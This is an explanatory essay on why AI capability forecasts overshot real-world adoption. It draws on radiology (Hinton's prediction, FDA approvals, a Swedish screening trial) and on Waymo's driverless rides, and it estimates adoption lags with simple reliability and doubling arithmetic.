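In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over reading images, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on many other things.

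The prediction held up fairly well on benchmarks. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Later products beat radiologists in tests on hundreds of diseases.

The advice did badly. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. There are about 37,500 radiologists in total, according to WFTV's *Are radiologists in demand?* Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, reports official projections that employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.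 An ageing population and wider insurance coverage also raised demand for scans, so these figures don't show that AI created the jobs. But because a radiology residency often takes five or six years, hospitals would have started to run short of new radiologists in about 2021 if they had followed the advice in 2016.

Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was right about the direction but wrong about the speed, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

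### Approved systems and tested systems

By the end of March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,164 AI devices for radiology, about three-quarters of the AI devices on its list, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. Authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients, because nearly all the devices went through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show only that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

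Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device authorised by December 5, 2025. Of 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial. Across all of medicine, they found only three devices with a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They found the trial registrations through links on the FDA's pages, so they may have missed some, but even ten times as many trials would cover less than 3% of the radiology devices.

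The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI chose whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

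The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced these cancers, but it rules out a 20% increase, the limit chosen in advance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

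### Why high scores did not replace radiologists

Most radiology products look for one finding in one type of image. Mousa notes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of products.

Distribution shift between hospitals also makes the scores less reliable. A tool's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on another hospital's data, and among models whose number of test sites was reported in 2024, 38% had been tested at only one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies using AUC, the chance that a system ranks a scan with cancer above one without it. The average AUC is 0.89, but a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96.

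People also work differently when they have a tool. The FDA approved an early kind of detection software for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 clinics used it on about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which the clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that a film was clear. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can also slow down radiologists, who have to sort the true detections from the false ones. A forecaster who had correctly predicted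 the spread of the 1998 software would still have been wrong to expect it to find more cancers.

Regulation and liability keep a doctor involved even where the software works. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, since one fault could harm many patients at once. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* counters that replacing them would move the risk to patients. Katz's claim is hard to support beyond a few tasks, such as breast screening, because researchers have tested so few devices for their effect on patient outcomes.

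Finally, reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. It took up 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. If AI removed 44% of that reading, as in the Swedish trial, it would free 0.36 × 0.44 = 16% of a working day, and the same staff could handle about 19% more scans. That is less than the 25% rise in radiologists' caseloads between 2018 and early 2025. If AI did all the reading, the same staff could handle 56% more scans. The 36% may be too low today, because many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read, as a reader of Mousa's article points out.

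### Self-driving cars

Forecasts for driving were also too early:

| Forecast | Made in | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: cars without steering wheels in a ride service | 2016 | 2021 | no service; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Elon Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | none that year |
| A million Waymo rides a week | 2025 | early 2026 | about 650,000 in September 2026 |

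The last row comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which extended a trend instead of repeating a promise. Rides with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months. The outcome is an estimate based on Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, which reports 357,000 rides a week in California, where Waymo has driven 55% of its miles. If California's share of rides is similar, the total is about 650,000 a week, and the doubling time since April 2025 has been about a year.

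Waymo's driverless robotaxi service was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023), and by June 2026 the total was 271.3 million.

Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any injury were down 82%. The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the work. The human figures leave out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results are therefore strong evidence that the cars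 are safer than human drivers on those streets, but weaker evidence about driving in general.

### The cost of rare cases

Human drivers set a high safety standard. Where Waymo operates, they have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. A car that drove 99.99% of its miles without such a crash would have 100 per million miles, almost 500 times the human rate.

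Raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.99% means cutting its failures 100-fold. If a system starts at 50% and its failure rate halves at a steady pace, it needs log₂(50/1) = 5.6 halvings to reach 99%, then log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 more to reach 99.99%. At 0.6 halvings a year, roughly the pace METR found for Tesla's system, the first stretch would take about 9 years and the second about 11.

The pace is also likely to slow, because the remaining failures come from rarer situations. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a situation that comes up once every 1,000 miles occurs about 4,000 times a week, while one that comes up once every 10 million miles occurs only once in two and a half weeks. Engineers have few examples of the rarer situation to learn from, and fixing it hardly changes the overall failure rate.

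Measuring rare failures also takes many miles of driving. If a car has driven n miles without a serious crash, its true rate is below about 3/n per mile with 95% confidence. At a human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, showing that the car is safer than a human driver takes 3 / 0.21 = 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo's first million miles were too few to show this.

In radiology, the same gap in reliability determines whether AI saves labour. One doctor interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift. A system that is right 99% of the time would get one or two of them wrong, and the doctor would have to check them all because nobody would know which. At 99.99%, it would make one mistake every 50 to 67 shifts. Improving from 90% to 99% might therefore save little work, while the apparently smaller improvement from 99% to 99.99% lets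 people stop checking. Scores from a single try can make a system seem closer to that point than it is, as they did on Humanity's First Exam.

### Adding a lag to a projection

The simplest correction is to project a date for the capability and then add a lag taken from similar technologies. Here the lag runs from the first strong result, or from approval or launch, until about half of the possible users have adopted the technology:

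| Technology | Start | Wide use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI models in business | ChatGPT, November 2022 | half of firms, mid-2026 | 3.5 years |
| AI as an aid to radiologists | CheXNet, 2017 | 48% of US radiologists, 2024 | 7 years |
| Early mammography software | approval, 1998 | 74% of mammograms, 2010 | up to 12 years |
| AI reading most scans alone | CheXNet, 2017 | not yet | over 9 years |

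Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* reports the business figure, which comes from Ramp's AI Index. The last row matters because a list of only completed cases leaves out the slowest ones and makes the typical lag look too short.

The same method can project when an AI agent that works by looking at a computer screen will complete tasks that would take a person a full day, with 80% success. For software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. Reaching eight hours takes log₂(480/70) = 2.8 doublings. At the two doubling times used earlier, 129 and 207 days, that would happen between February and September 2027. Visual computer use was about two years behind software, so it would reach eight hours in 2029.

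Adding 3.5 years to the early date and 12 years to the late one puts wide use between 2032 and 2041. The seven-year lag gives 2036. Starting from a newer model would move the capability date by less than a year, so nearly all of the nine-year range comes from the lag. The historical lags already include the time needed to reach higher reliability, so adding more for it would count it twice.

The choice of comparison should depend on who is harmed by a mistake and whether someone has to sign off on each result. Machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Mousa. The company that runs those systems also sets the rules for using them, and most mistakes do little harm. A system for diagnosing cancer should be compared with cases where adoption was slower.

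Once a technology is in use, its own growth is a better guide to its spread than a lag taken from another technology. Americans drive roughly 63 billion miles a week, and Waymo's mileage would have to double 7.3 times to reach 1% of that. If it doubles once a year, as Waymo's rides seem to have done recently, it will reach 1% in about 2034. At the earlier pace of one doubling every five months, it would do so in autumn 2029.

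### Will the lag last?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability, even though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they want research on how to make drug testing faster. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected transformative effects to take decades.

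The opposing argument is that general models spread faster than special-purpose ones. A hospital had to buy, test and connect a separate product for each finding, whereas one general model can do thousands of tasks. An update from its developer also improves it for every user. Half of the firms in Ramp's index were paying for AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. AI can also do some of the work that slows adoption, such as writing the software that connects it to an organisation's records.

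That speed is impressive, but a firm can pay for AI without changing how most of its staff work. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. General models could remove the problem of narrow products and probably reduce the drop in accuracy when a product moves to a new hospital, but they would not change Medicare's payment rule or the insurers' exclusions.

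Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job was plainly exposed to AI, so seeing them thrive should make people more confident about other jobs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because radiologists had protections that some other workers lack. Software developers, for instance, need no licence, and no public insurer requires a developer to approve each program. The lag seen in radiology is therefore probably much too long an estimate for programming.

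In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends his view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He also argues that no laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own research in 2027 should use shorter lags for that scenario, but some delays would remain. For example, even a far better driving system would need about 14 million real miles to show that it has fewer serious crashes than people. A fleet as large as Waymo's covers that distance in under a month, while a fleet one-twentieth the size would take well over a year.
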